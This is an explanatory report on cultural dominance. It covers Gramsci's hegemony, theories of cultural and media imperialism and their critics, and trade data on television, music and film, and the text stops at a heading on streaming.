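# Cultural Dominance: Hegemony, Cultural Imperialism and Their Application to Digital Platforms and Language Models

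## What social scientists mean by cultural dominance

Cultural dominance is a lasting imbalance in which one group's language, media or values become the standard for others. The group may be a social class, an ethnic majority, a country or a bloc of countries. Social scientists have studied it under several names, the best known being hegemony and cultural imperialism, and have looked for it in schoolbooks, news wires, film imports, television schedules and the spread of English. More recently, critics have applied these terms to streaming platforms and to language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that learn from large amounts of text to produce new text.

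The terms for cultural dominance have different meanings. They came out of different political disputes, and the theorists who developed them disagree about whether dominance must be intentional, whether it requires force, whether it exists only between countries, and whether it is bad by definition.

### Gramsci and rule by consent

The oldest theory of cultural dominance still in wide use comes from Antonio Gramsci (1891–1937), a Sardinian journalist who led the Italian Communist Party until Mussolini's regime arrested him in November 1926. Marxists at the time expected economic crisis to turn workers against capitalism, and the Russian Revolution of 1917 seemed to confirm this. In Italy, however, the workers' movement that occupied factories in Turin in 1919 and 1920 collapsed, and fascism then won over some of the people the communists had hoped to lead. This defeat led Gramsci to ask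 why so many people accepted, and sometimes defended, an order that in his view did not serve them. He worked on the answer in prison between 1929 and 1935, filling about three thousand pages with notes that he never prepared for publication.

His answer was hegemony, by which he meant rule that rests largely on the consent of the ruled, because the rulers' outlook has become common sense. Russian Marxists already used the word for the working class's leadership of its allies. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Antonio Gramsci* explains, nineteenth-century Italian writers had used it for gradually winning a population over to the new national state. Gramsci combined the two meanings and applied the concept to any class that rules or hopes to.

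Gramsci's *Selections from the Prison Notebooks* (1971), the standard English edition, contains the passage that most later writers start from, in which he distinguishes two levels of society. "Political society" is the state in the narrow sense, the courts, police and army, which command and punish. "Civil society" is the mass of organizations ordinarily called private, such as churches, newspapers and associations. Through these organizations, a ruling group obtains what Gramsci called, in his own quotation marks, "spontaneous" consent. People feel that they give it freely, but it is historically caused by the prestige that the dominant group gains from its position in the economy. The state holds coercion in reserve for those who refuse and for crises in which consent fails generally. Gramsci therefore described the state as a whole as "hegemony protected by the armour of coercion."

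An employer can rely less on force, and hire fewer guards, if workers learned at school that wages reflect merit and heard the same from the priest and the newspaper. Gramsci thought a class also has to give up some of its immediate interests and make real compromises with the groups it wants to lead, because persuasion alone would not win their consent. It also needs people to do the persuading. Gramsci called them intellectuals, and he extended the term to managers, technicians, officials and anyone else whose job involves instructing or organizing others.

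In this theory, common sense is the set of beliefs that people take for granted and seldom examine, a mix of religion, folklore and inherited maxims that are not quite consistent with one another. Gramsci saw a "healthy nucleus" of practical judgment in it. He also noticed that people often act against the beliefs they profess, like a man who calls strikers troublemakers and then goes on strike with his workmates. He worried about resignation, because people do not argue against an arrangement that looks like a fact of nature, and a ruling outlook that seems natural hardly needs defending.

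Capturing the government is therefore not enough to change a society. Gramsci explained this in military terms from the First World War. In Russia the state had been everything and civil society "primordial and gelatinous," so a frontal assault, or "war of manoeuvre," could succeed. In western Europe the state was only an outer ditch, with "a powerful system of fortresses and earthworks" behind it. A challenger there had to fight a "war of position" by gaining ground in schools, the press and associations, winning over intellectuals, and building a rival outlook that ordinary people could recognize as a more coherent version of what they already half believed. He expected this struggle to be slow and to demand sacrifice, but to be decisive once won.

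Gramsci did not use "hegemony" as a pejorative, since he wanted the workers to achieve it. Readers still disagree about how much freedom he meant "consent" to imply. In *Hegemony and Democracy in Gramsci's Prison Notebooks*, Riley describes one camp that reads the notes as a plan for revolutionary dictatorship, a Leninism for the West, and another that thinks hegemony is impossible without democracy. Riley thinks that by hegemony Gramsci meant leadership through reasons that people can weigh for themselves, which presupposes pluralism but usually takes a revolution to achieve.

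Later uses of the word "hegemony" keep its ambiguity about what counts as consent. If consent means a judgment that people reach with alternatives in view, a hegemonic culture may deserve its position. If it means only that nobody protests, an observer cannot infer domination from the fact that people go along, because fear, habit and honest satisfaction look alike from outside. Gramsci's remark about beliefs that people's conduct contradicts helps to tell these apart, but only partly, since people contradict themselves for many reasons.

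Gramsci also briefly applied the idea to relations between countries. He wrote that every relationship of hegemony is an educational one, and that such relationships exist between nations and civilizations as well as between classes. He described an "imperialistic and hegemonic expansion" of French culture in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Gramsci had studied linguistics at Turin, and he gave language a large role in the process because he thought that a language contains a conception of the world.

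### From classes to countries

The theory of dominance between countries owes more to Latin America than to these scattered remarks. In the 1950s and 1960s, economists there developed dependency theory, which attributed the region's poverty to its unequal dealings with Europe and the United States. According to American Foreign Relations' *Cultural Imperialism*, Chilean communication scholars adopted the concept around the 1970 election that brought Salvador Allende, a socialist, to the presidency. They reasoned that a country's press and television could be dependent in the same way as its economy. The rival account was modernization theory, the liberal view that poorer countries would develop by adopting Western institutions, including mass media. Ampuja (2019), in *Four Moments of International Communication Research in the Cold War and Beyond*, describes the field in those decades as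 a battle between liberal internationalism and theories of imperialism.

The most quoted definition of cultural imperialism comes from the American media scholar Herbert Schiller. In *Communication and Cultural Domination* (1976), he defined it as the sum of the processes that bring a society into the modern world system, by which he meant a capitalist system with the United States at its center. Through these processes, outside interests have "attracted, pressured, forced, and sometimes bribed" the society's ruling group into shaping institutions that match, or even promote, the values and structures of the center.

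Suppose a newly independent country is setting up television. No one invades, but a foreign manufacturer offers equipment on good terms, advertisers promise revenue, and advisers recommend the system they grew up with. The ministry ends up with a commercial network that depends on advertising and fills its evenings with cheap imported series. Schiller thought this kind of influence spread mainly through the commercialization of broadcasting. His definition therefore covers something that a count of foreign programs would miss, since a schedule made entirely at home may still follow an imported model of what television is for. It also shifts the focus of Gramsci's idea of consent to local elites, leaving open what the audience thinks of the programs.

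In 1977 the British scholar Oliver Boyd-Barrett proposed a more tightly defined concept, media imperialism. According to White's literature review, *Reconsidering Cultural Imperialism Theory*, he held that it exists where the ownership, structure, distribution or content of one country's media, singly or together, come under substantial pressure from the media interests of another country or countries, "without proportionate reciprocation of influence by the country so affected." Perlego's e-book *Media Imperialism* traces the definition to three observations Boyd-Barrett made in the 1970s: British, French and American agencies dominated the international supply of news; Hollywood studios dominated the supply of films and television entertainment, so that many countries relied heavily on American imports; and British broadcasting and newspapers kept a strong hold on Ireland half a century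 after independence.

The Irish case shows that the theory was never only about rich countries and poor ones. The theory didn't depend on conquest either. According to the publisher's description of Boyd-Barrett's *Media Imperialism*, some of the early scholars worked in Latin American countries that had never been formal colonies of the United States.

Many scholars found Boyd-Barrett's definition too narrow to cover the variety of ways one culture can hold power over another. But its narrowness is useful because a researcher can find out who owns a country's stations, who distributes its films, what share of the schedule comes from abroad, and whether anything flows back. The Bolivian scholar Luis Ramiro Beltrán defined cultural imperialism more broadly, as a verifiable process in which a nation "imposes on other countries" its beliefs, knowledge, norms of behavior and whole style of life.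 This is closer to what most people worry about, but imperialism in this sense is much harder to establish because it requires evidence about what people believe and where they got those beliefs.

### The dispute over a new information order

These definitions appeared during a diplomatic dispute over international news, and White counts the theory of cultural imperialism among the main ideas behind one side of it. During the 1970s, governments in Asia, Africa and Latin America objected that a handful of Western companies supplied most of the world's news. Many of these governments belonged to the Non-Aligned Movement of states that had joined neither Cold War bloc. By one reported estimate, ten news items went from the developed West to developing countries for each one that went the other way. The protesting governments took the complaint to UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education,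 science and culture, and asked for a New World Information and Communication Order. They wanted a more balanced flow of news, stronger national media and the right of each state to make its own communication policy. A commission led by the Irish statesman Seán MacBride supported much of their case in its 1980 report, *Many Voices, One World*.

The United States and Britain responded with the principle of the "free flow of information." They argued that news and entertainment should cross borders as readers and buyers wished, and that a new order would let governments censor. That warning was credible where the government calling for a new order also ran the newspapers. Supporters of the new order replied that a free flow between unequal partners is in practice one-way. Schiller devoted a chapter of his 1976 book to the free-flow doctrine and classed it with the diplomacy of cultural domination.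 The United States and Britain both left UNESCO in the mid-1980s, and the initiative faded.

Much of the argument did not refute the opposing claims, because a flow of news can be both free of censorship and badly lopsided. The lasting disagreement was about remedies, particularly whether a state that limits foreign media protects its citizens' culture or its own control over them.

### Dominance without a dominator

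Schiller, Boyd-Barrett and Beltrán all describe domination between countries. The American political philosopher Iris Marion Young used "cultural imperialism" for domination within a country. Her *Five Faces of Oppression* (Young, 2014), a reprint of work from around 1990, lists it as one of five forms of oppression, along with exploitation, marginalization, powerlessness and violence. *Five Faces of State Oppression*, an essay from the Center for Stateless Society, an anarchist think tank, cites her definition, under which a dominant group's experience and culture are treated as universal and become the standard for everyone.

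A sticking plaster sold as "flesh-colored" that matches only pale skin is a small example of cultural dominance. Pale skin is treated as the norm and all other skin as a special case, even if the manufacturer dislikes nobody. Young's general account of oppression explains how this can happen without a culprit. She writes that "oppression" once meant the tyranny of a ruling group, but that the social movements of the 1960s and 1970s extended it to the everyday practices of a well-intentioned society, including its unexamined habits, symbols and institutional rules. Most of the people who keep such a system running are "simply doing their jobs or living their lives."

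Young held that for every oppressed group, another group is privileged in relation to it and so has an interest in the current arrangement. Her account is distinctive in that a group can have this interest without intending to oppress anyone, which makes it closer to Gramsci's idea of common sense than to Schiller's account of bribed officials. Unlike Gramsci, she does not trace everything back to class. She argues that race, sex, age and sexuality have dynamics of their own, and that the same person may belong to a dominant group in one respect and a subordinate one in another.

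### What cultural dominance is not

Cultures have always borrowed from one another. Europeans took their numerals from India by way of the Arab world, and the British took tea from China. Diffusion is the spread of a practice, word or technique from one group to another, regardless of which group holds power over the other. The borrower may pick one item, leave the rest, and send something back. Under cultural dominance, by contrast, influence runs mostly one way for a long time, and the receivers come to judge themselves by the source culture's standards. The line between the two is blurred, since a single borrowed item, such as numerals, can become a universal standard without making its inventors powerful.

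Soft power is a more closely related concept. Joseph Nye (1937–2025), a Harvard political scientist who also served as an American assistant secretary of defense, introduced the term in *Bound to Lead* in 1990, according to a 2026 reader on his *Soft Power*. It means getting what you want through attraction, without coercion or payment. Nye's *Soft Power and Higher Education* attributes this attraction to a country's culture, political ideals and policies, and holds that soft power grows when others see those policies as legitimate.

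Soft power is the ability to get a wanted outcome, whereas cultural dominance is a condition that may not help any government get what it wants. Teenagers can love American films and still march against American wars. Conversely, a small country may persuade its neighbors because they admire its conduct, even though hardly anyone outside it speaks its language or watches its television. The two ideas overlap only at "attracted" in Schiller's list of verbs, since the others, which cover pressure, force and bribery, describe what Nye ruled out. Nye presented soft power to governments and universities as a resource they could build up, while Schiller, writing for different readers, described much the same resource as a threat to those on the receiving end.

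Set side by side, the definitions make quite different demands on anyone who wants to show that a case falls under them.

| Concept | Intent | Coercion | Nation state | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gramsci's hegemony | Partly: people organize consent, but prestige also produces it | Held in reserve behind consent | No: classes first, nations by extension | No: workers may seek it too |
| Schiller's cultural imperialism | Usually: bribing and forcing need an agent, attracting does not | Possible, one means among several | A society facing the center of a world system | Implied by his argument, absent from the wording |
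| Boyd-Barrett's media imperialism | No | Substantial outside pressure, which may be purely commercial | Yes | No: unequal influence is enough |
| Beltrán's cultural imperialism | Implied by "imposes" | Implied by "imposes" | Yes | Not stated |
| Young's cultural imperialism | No | No | No: groups within a society | Yes: it is a form of oppression |
| Nye's soft power | Yes: somebody wants an outcome | Excluded | Usually | No |

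Critics have often charged cultural imperialism theory with imagining a plot against a helpless audience, and some of its writers invited the charge. Paul Siu-Nam Lee observed in 1988 that talk of cultural imperialism assumed an active role for the dominating country and damage to the dominated one. But as the table shows, the objection applies to some accounts more than others. Proof that no one planned the dominance would count against Beltrán's account and weaken Schiller's, but it would not affect Boyd-Barrett's or Young's.

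### Four claims inside one phrase

Someone who says that one culture dominates another may be making one or more of four claims. The breakdown into four claims and the labels for them are new to this report. They are meant to match each kind of evidence with the claim it can support.

The supply claim is that one culture's products, language or values are far more available to other cultures than theirs are to it. Boyd-Barrett's points about distribution and content are claims of this kind, as is the ten-to-one estimate of news traffic. Researchers can settle such claims with trade records and program schedules.

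The uptake claim is that people elsewhere choose those products or are led to use them. It covers both because Gramsci's consent and Schiller's list of verbs range from free attraction to force. Viewing figures and language enrollments show uptake, but they seldom show whether people chose or were led. If a cinema shows only foreign films and nobody comes, the supply claim is true but the uptake claim is false.

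The effect claim is that the influence changes the receivers' language, practices or beliefs. Beltrán asserted this outright, and Gramsci's idea of common sense and Young's idea of the norm both depend on something like it. Causation is hard to establish because people who already like a foreign culture may seek out its films, and two countries may grow alike because both became richer. To show an effect, a researcher needs to compare people who were exposed to the influence with similar people who were not, preferably where chance or geography, rather than their own taste, determined who was exposed.

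The power claim is that the imbalance rests on or serves the power of the source, and that the receivers cannot exert similar influence in return. Schiller's account of a world system and Boyd-Barrett's point about missing reciprocation are versions of this claim. The relevant evidence concerns ownership, law, money, and whether the receiving country could in practice build a rival network, refuse the imports, or find an audience abroad for its own work.

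Almost any combination of these claims can be true while the others are false. Viewers may watch a foreign series every night without changing their opinions. A borrowed word may change everyday speech without giving its source any power. Cultural dominance in the full sense requires the first three claims to hold together over time, because something cannot be a standard if nobody encounters, uses or follows it. Cultural imperialism also requires the fourth.

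## Disputes over whether cultural imperialism is a sound concept

Some critics of cultural imperialism theory accept that American films and programs are widely shown abroad but see no use in calling this "imperialism". They argue either that the idea is too loose to test or that viewers choose to watch.

### A term that covers too much

In a 1981 assessment of research on media imperialism, the American communication scholar Fred Fejes criticized the concept as too loose. Researchers had produced many descriptions of how Western companies controlled the world's news and entertainment, he wrote, but had no theory to connect them. He warned that the concept could come to explain everything about the media in poor countries, and therefore nothing in particular. For example, if imperialism includes stations that import American serials, stations that make their own serials in the American style,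 and stations that make original dramas but depend on advertising, it is hard to name a station it excludes.

Fejes's example was William Read's 1976 book on the overseas expansion of American media companies. This expansion alarmed the critics, but Read concluded that the market benefited both the sellers and their foreign customers. Fejes thought researchers needed a theory as a standard for judging such a conclusion, and he proposed dependency theory. In *Cultural Imperialism* (1991), the British scholar John Tomlinson agreed with Fejes about Read and argued that domination is part of what "imperialism" means, so anyone who uses the word has already assumed it.

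Under this defense, the theory assumes domination from the outset, so it cannot use the spread of American programs to prove it. Boyd-Barrett's definition partly avoids this problem because it leaves open whether influence flows both ways. Schiller's definition is more vulnerable because one of its verbs is "attracted," and most foreign influences attract someone.

Fejes also noticed that most of the research covered only ownership and distribution. Writers motivated by fear for national cultures seldom examined whether those cultures were being damaged. They had evidence for the supply claim and some for the power claim, but they assumed the effect claim was true.

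### Four arguments under one name

Tomlinson declined to define cultural imperialism. He thought that scholars who wrote of "the cultural imperialism thesis" mistook separate arguments for a single thesis. He sorted these arguments into four "discourses," or ways of talking, concerned with the media, the nation, global capitalism and modernity.

Writers on the media tend either to leave culture out, as Schiller did when he traced corporate strategies, or to infer it from the product. Ariel Dorfman and Armand Mattelart's *How to Read Donald Duck*, written in Chile in 1971, took the second approach. It found in Disney comics an obsession with money and a picture of poor countries as childlike places with treasure for the taking. Tomlinson found many of its readings plausible, but he also cited Martin Barker, who had shown that critics interpreted Donald's miserly Uncle Scrooge in four different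 ways, including as a device for hiding the power of the capitalist class and as a parody of the capitalist. Tomlinson wrote that an imported comic has no more direct cultural significance than imported blank paper until someone reads it.

Describing cultural imperialism in terms of nations implies that a foreign culture is invading a native one. But people make culture, so a practice can be native to a place only in the sense that it has become established there, and it is unclear how long that takes or whether the process ever ends. It is also unclear whether the native culture should be that of a nation or of a smaller group within it. A government that protests against American television may be defending a national culture that itself puts pressure on Basque or Catalan culture.

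Marxists treat capitalism, rather than a country, as the invader, though Tomlinson observed that they soon slip back into talking about the United States. He thought it undeniable that cities, shops and airports in different countries were growing more alike. To show that this likeness amounts to domination, a critic also has to argue that consumer culture cannot give people a meaningful life.

Critics of modernity object to the spread of a whole way of life, including cities, mass communication, secular states and faith in science. Tomlinson found this the most interesting version of the cultural imperialism argument, but he pointed out that people without clean water may think getting it is worth the cultural risk, and that if they accept the water, it is hard to say why they should refuse motorways and fast food. By the end of the book he preferred the term globalization. He used imperialism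 to mean the intended spread of a social system from one center, whereas globalization links all parts of the world with much less purpose.

The four arguments Tomlinson distinguishes are directed at different parties, so evidence against one may not weaken another. If Brazilian networks replaced American exports, the complaint about American domination would weaken, but the complaint about capitalism would still stand as long as those networks depended on advertising. Having four uses makes the term inconvenient, but it does not make the term mistaken, provided that writers say which use they mean. Tomlinson's point about purpose also does not affect Boyd-Barrett's definition.

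### The defense that the theory describes a system

Defenders of the theory answer that its critics look for its effects at the wrong level. White's review, *Reconsidering Cultural Imperialism Theory*, calls it a critical theory, meaning a loose family of ideas that applies to whole societies and is not meant to predict how one viewer will respond to one program. Schiller took this position in a 1979 essay. He saw no point in measuring the effect of single films or series, because they reinforce one another, and he argued that together they affect the path of development a country takes.

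Ampuja grants that the usual objections are valid on their own terms, but argues that they miss the early theorists' main target, the commercialization of public speech in rich and poor countries alike. He cites a study of Asian media by Chadha and Kavoori (2000), who found that government policy and audience tastes held back Western programs even as the region's broadcasters adopted the American commercial model.

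This is a good defense of the supply and power claims, and it can be tested, since some countries have kept strong public broadcasters and others have not. It supports the effect claim less well. Schiller also wrote that the outlook of the center's ruling sector shapes and structures "consciousness throughout the system at large," which must mean the consciousness of the people in it. His evidence for this effect was largely the advance of consumer capitalism, which the media were supposed to help explain. The defense still supports the narrower thesis that outside commercial pressure can decide what kind of media a country has, however its viewers interpret the programs.

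Scholars who want to keep the theory disagree about how to repair it. The British media scholar Colin Sparks published a reconsidered version in 2012, and Nordenstreng (2013), in *How the New World Order and Imperialism Challenge Media Studies*, disputed it. Ampuja objects that Sparks confines imperialism to rivalry between large developed states and so leaves out private companies. Others would drop the term. According to American Foreign Relations, some historians and sociologists prefer "cultural transmission," which avoids prejudging one side as dominator and the other as victim. However, that term does not convey Boyd-Barrett's observation that influence may go only one way.

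### Who may speak for a culture

People who say that a culture is under attack are speaking on its behalf, and Tomlinson asked what gives them the right. At a UNESCO conference in Mexico City in 1982, the French delegate denounced American domination of the trade in cultural goods and called for the protection of national cultures. The French press was indignant, and the television page of *Le Monde* complained that French television was boring. The delegate claimed to speak for France and so, in effect, did the newspapers. Both had some real support, but their supporters had not spoken for themselves. Only nations hold seats at UNESCO, so peoples such as the Quechua and the Guarani of South America had no delegates, and Tomlinson admitted that he knew of no discussion of cultural imperialism in their languages.

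This is a serious difficulty for theories like Beltrán's, which depend on identifying a nation's own beliefs and style of life before showing that another nation has displaced them. It is equally a problem for those who reply that people express their preference by watching an American series, since they too attribute views to the public that it has not stated. Unequal supply causes some of the public's silence. Tomlinson cites Rohan Samarajiwa's analysis of the world news market, which showed how its economics kept out agencies from poorer countries. Tomlinson also predicted that no publisher would ever translate his own book into Quechua or Guarani, because there would be no market for it.

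### Whether choosing the import makes it harmless

Tomlinson's book opens with a photograph of an Aboriginal family watching television outdoors on the edge of the Tanami desert in Australia. The accompanying text presents Western culture as a threat to theirs. But the family seems to be watching by choice, and Tomlinson asks what it could mean to call this domination.

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who grew up in Ghana, argues in *The Case for Contamination* (2006) that the concept of cultural imperialism usually means very little. He starts from individuals rather than nations or peoples, and values cultural variety because people are entitled to options. It therefore makes no sense to him to preserve variety by trapping people in ways of life they want to leave. He objects that the theory treats people in poorer countries as "blank slates" on which global capitalism writes its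 message. He calls this condescending and false, and gives the example of a Zulu student who took some ideas about love and fatherhood from an American soap opera and firmly rejected others.

Appiah also doubts that there is an authentic culture to protect. The Asante of Ghana wove kente cloth with silk that European traders brought from Asia, and the traditional dress of Herero women in Namibia derives from the clothes of nineteenth-century German missionaries.

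The best reply to Appiah's position is one he attributes to people who want to preserve traditional dress among the Zao of Vietnam. They say that the Zao "have no real choice," because cheap Western clothes have flooded their markets and they can no longer afford silk. Appiah accepts that this would be a problem, but says the problem would be poverty. If the Zao grow richer and still wear T-shirts, he says, that is their choice.

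But his test may come too late. Suppose the Zao grow rich only after thirty years, when the last weavers have retired without training anyone and the children have worn T-shirts all their lives. If the Zao then buy better T-shirts, they choose freely, but the earlier imports have helped form their taste. Philosophers call a taste that has adjusted to what was available an adaptive preference.

Appiah's examples suggest an answer to this too. The grandparents' love of silk also depended on what traders happened to bring, so if unequal supply discredits a preference, it discredits nearly all of them, including the traditional ones. Some critics of modernity come close to accepting this. According to American Foreign Relations, they admit that people in receiving societies choose, but hold that the modern capitalist environment conditions and manipulates their choices. If that is true of every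 choice, nobody can tell a dominated person from a free one, and the charge of domination becomes meaningless.

The reply is stronger as a point about the terms of supply than about the quality of people's tastes. The Zao had no say in what arrived in their markets and could not send anything comparable back, and this would be true even if all of them liked the T-shirts. Appiah's own principle also implies that the end of silk weaving is a loss, because it takes an option away from people who are entitled to options. He would still oppose banning the shirts, but he is happy for a Welsh arts council to pay for festivals of bards, so his objection is to compulsion and to outsiders telling people what to value in their own traditions.

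### Variety within countries and between them

The American economist Tyler Cowen (2002) makes a different objection in *Creative Destruction*. He argues that people who fear a uniform world focus on how much the choices available in one country differ from those in another, when they should focus on the range of choices open to people within each country. In his view, trade tends to widen that range while making the choices more alike from country to country, so a traveler may see the world becoming duller while its inhabitants have more to choose from.

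Two hypothetical countries, Aru and Bel, have no dishes in common. Aru's cooks make six dishes and Bel's make four. When trade opens, each country might adopt all the other's dishes and keep its own. Alternatively, Aru's restaurant chains might undersell Bel's cooks, who give up three of their four dishes, while the fourth becomes popular in both countries.

| | Before trade | Trade, nothing lost | Trade, three dishes lost |
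|---|---|---|---|
| Dishes on offer in Aru | 6 | 10 | 7 |
| Dishes on offer in Bel | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| Dishes found in only one country | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Dishes in the world | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Dishes in Bel that began in Bel | 4 of 4 | 4 of 10 | 1 of 7 |

If nothing is lost, Cowen's point holds fully. The countries have become identical, and everyone has more to choose from. He adds that preferring the original arrangement means caring more about the contrast between the two countries than about the people in them, and that the world of 1450 was very diverse but hardly anyone alive then could enjoy that diversity.

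The last column also fits his description, since each menu is longer than before and the two are the same. But three dishes have vanished from the world, and Bel now gets six of its seven from Aru. Comparing variety within and between countries reveals neither this loss nor whose dishes survived. Cowen acknowledges that exchange has never taken place on a level playing field, and that in Tahiti many traditional arts declined as they lost status to Western goods or stopped being profitable.

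A longer menu may not mean more variety in what people eat, either. To measure variety as ecologists do, one squares each dish's share of all meals, adds the squares, and divides one by the total. When the people of Bel ate their four dishes equally often, the result was four. If one imported dish now takes 70 percent of meals and the other six take 5 percent each, the squares add up to 0.505 and the result is about two. By this measure, variety in Bel has halved, even though the menu has grown from four dishes to seven. Cowen could fairly answer that people who eat the same thing every day by choice have lost nothing, which leads back to the argument about the Zao. A blog review, Three-Toed Sloth's *Rootless Cosmopolites of the World, Unite!* (2003), found his case attractive but complained that he never defines diversity, and doubted that variety between cultures can be compared with variety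 within one.

Lastly, Cowen concedes that the benefits of exchange depend partly on people who do not share his cosmopolitan outlook, because artists are often more creative when they are somewhat provincial. If so, the variety that trade spreads within countries comes partly from the differences between them, and a country that loses its own style has less to offer the others.

He also limits his argument to music, literature, film, food and the visual arts, setting aside religion, manners, family life and the freedom to stay out of the market. Food suits his case because one diner can order the old dish while another orders the new one. But a language or code of manners is useful only while other people keep to it, so people who want to keep the old one can lose it through their neighbors' choices.

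## Trade figures for films, television, music and streaming

Import counts can help show whether people choose foreign films and programs or have little else on offer. Researchers have counted imports on television schedules since the early 1970s, and later on music charts and in streaming catalogs. Counts from schedules and catalogs are evidence of what was available, while counts of what people watched or played are also evidence of uptake.

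### Surveys of television schedules

UNESCO commissioned the first worldwide survey of trade in television programs from two Finnish researchers, Kaarle Nordenstreng and Tapio Varis. They collected questionnaires from more than 50 countries and published the results in *Television Traffic* (1974). Programs flowed one way, from a few large exporters to everyone else, and most were entertainment. The United States exported about 150,000 hours a year, more than three times as much as Britain, France and West Germany combined. Hamid Mowlana reviewed this work in UNESCO's *International Flow of Information* (1985) and noted that it did not cover who owned the stations or what the imported programs meant for the cultures that received them.

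Four rich countries (Canada, Australia, Japan and the United Kingdom) supplied about two thirds of what American companies earned from foreign distribution, according to a passage from the survey that the magazine Cinema Canada quoted.

Varis repeated the survey in 1983 and described the results in an interview with the Latin American journal Chasqui (1984). Foreign programs still filled about a third of airtime on average, with no clear change in ten years. The regions differed a good deal, and many of the imports were not American. Multiplying the imported share of airtime by the American share of imports gives a rough figure for how much of the schedule was American.

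| Region, 1983 | Imports, share of airtime | American share of imports | American share of airtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America | about 50% | about 75% | about 37% |
| Western Europe | about 30% | 44% | about 13% |
| Arab countries | 42% | 32% | about 13% |

In the United States, imports filled less than 1 percent of airtime. *Reasons for the US dominance of the international trade in television programmes* (Hoskins and Mirus, 1988) cites Varis's finding that the Eastern Bloc was the only region where the United States was not the leading supplier. Television stations there still bought 57 percent of their foreign programs from outside the socialist countries, while Western Europe bought only about 3 percent of its imports from socialist countries. The main change Varis saw was growth in regional trade, with about a third of the Arab countries' imports coming from other Arab countries.

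Xu, Fu and Straubhaar (2013), in *National Self-Sufficiency in Broadcast Television Programming*, tried to explain such differences using airtime figures for 20 countries or territories in 1962, 1972, 1982, 1991 and 2001. They left out China and India because their governments tightly controlled foreign programming. The most consistent predictor was audience size, measured by the number of television sets. When that number doubled, the odds of a domestic program filling a given stretch of airtime (its share divided by the remainder) rose by about 30 percent, which would raise a 50 percent share to about 57 percent. The odds for American programs fell by about 18 percent, which would reduce a 30 percent share to 26 percent.

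American programs also filled less airtime in countries that were culturally further from the United States on an index of national values by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede. Doubling this distance lowered the odds by about 10 percent over the whole day and 13 percent in prime time. Xu and colleagues concluded that market size mattered more than culture, but comparing the two percentages cannot establish this, because doubling a country's television sets is not comparable to doubling its distance on a values index. Each calculation also used only about 65 to 75 observations, many of them from the same countries ten years apart.

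With audience size held constant, domestic programs declined and American ones gained over the four decades, but neither trend was statistically significant. The number of television sets was growing in most countries, so these trends do not mean that viewers were seeing fewer domestic programs.

### Why large markets export

A television program is expensive to make but cheap to copy, and one household watching it doesn't leave less for others. The cost per viewer therefore falls as the audience grows, which favors producers with many well-off viewers at home.

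Suppose a drama in a large, rich country reaches 20 million homes and advertisers pay six cents per home for each hour. The drama earns $1.2 million an hour, so its producers can spend $1 million an hour and still make a profit before any foreign sales. Anything a foreign station pays above the cost of dubbing and delivery is extra profit.

In a small country, a modest local drama costs $50,000 to make, reaches 1 million homes and earns $60,000 an hour. A foreign drama that cost twenty times as much to make sells there for $5,000. Despite its bigger budget, the import reaches 30 percent fewer homes because viewers prefer their own stories. A medium-sized country with the same tastes but 4 million homes pays $20,000 for the import.

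| Per hour | Small country | Medium-sized country |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising from the local drama | $60,000 | $240,000 |
| Cost of making it | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| **Station keeps** | **$10,000** | **$190,000** |
| Advertising from the import | $42,000 | $168,000 |
| Price of the import | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| **Station keeps** | **$37,000** | **$148,000** |

The small country's station buys the import, although more people would have watched a local drama, while the medium-sized country's station makes its own drama. Smaller countries seldom sell dramas to the large one, because a $50,000 drama looks cheap beside a million-dollar one. If the $50,000 drama attracted a tenth of the large country's homes, it would earn the station there $120,000, less than the $200,000 the station keeps from its own drama.

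This mechanism explains much of what the surveys found, including why countries with larger audiences produce more at home and why the United States imported almost nothing. It also explains why rich countries supplied most of the income, since sellers charge each buyer what it can afford. *From Telenovelas to Netflix* (Straubhaar, Santillana and colleagues, 2021) reports that American programs cost Latin American stations far less than making equivalent programs would have. Xu and colleagues report a similar pattern for cinema, where domestic films took more of the box office in large markets and in countries culturally distant from the United States.

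Beltrán's definition of cultural imperialism requires imposition, and nobody in the example imposes anything. The example could still meet Boyd-Barrett's definition, because the small country cannot sell anything comparable in return. It also shows why import shares are poor evidence of taste, since the small country's schedule is full of foreign drama that its viewers like less than domestic drama.

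### Cultural proximity

The 30 percent penalty in the example represents what Joseph Straubhaar in 1991 called cultural proximity, the tendency of audiences to prefer media close to their own language and culture. His best-known cases come from Brazil, where TV Globo opened in Rio de Janeiro in 1965 in partnership with the American company Time-Life. Time-Life recommended filling the schedule with American shows, and Globo came last among the city's four stations. Its ratings improved only after a change of management, when it turned to local news, music, variety shows and telenovelas, the serial dramas that became Latin America's most popular genre.

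Other countries were slower to follow. In 1983 Varis still found that foreign programs in Latin America were more prominent at peak hours than over the whole day, except in Brazil and Cuba. According to Straubhaar and colleagues, national programs increasingly took over the most popular hours on the region's main networks, and Brazil and Mexico began exporting to their neighbors. American programs kept an audience, and a growing number of middle-class and younger viewers have turned to foreign services such as Netflix.

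This history is evidence against the prediction that a one-way flow would overwhelm national television, at least where the home market is large. It does less to answer Schiller's worry about imported models of television, because the telenovela began when the American company Colgate-Palmolive got Cuban producers to adapt the American soap opera, and the networks that made telenovelas depended on advertising.

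### Half a century of music charts

A song costs far less to make than a television drama, so a small home market should be less of a handicap in music. Ferreira and Waldfogel (2010) tested this in *Pop Internationalism*, using popular music charts since 1960 from 22 countries that made up more than 98 percent of the world music market. They found that countries traded more music when they were close together or shared a language, and that each country's share of the trade was roughly proportional to its share of the group's GDP. Relative to the size of its economy, the United States did worse than several smaller countries.

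Listeners also favored domestic music, and this bias grew sharply in the decade before the study. The spread of national MTV channels and the internet did not reduce domestic music consumption. Ferreira and Waldfogel kept both results in the version they published in 2013.

Music charts are better evidence of uptake than airtime is, because they record what became popular. But whether American music looks dominant depends on what its share is compared with. The United States has about a quarter of the world's economic output and about 4 percent of its people, so its share of music trade can be modest relative to its economy and still be several times its share of the world's population. Charts also omit less popular music, and they count a French rap song as French even though rap came from New York.

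### What people stream

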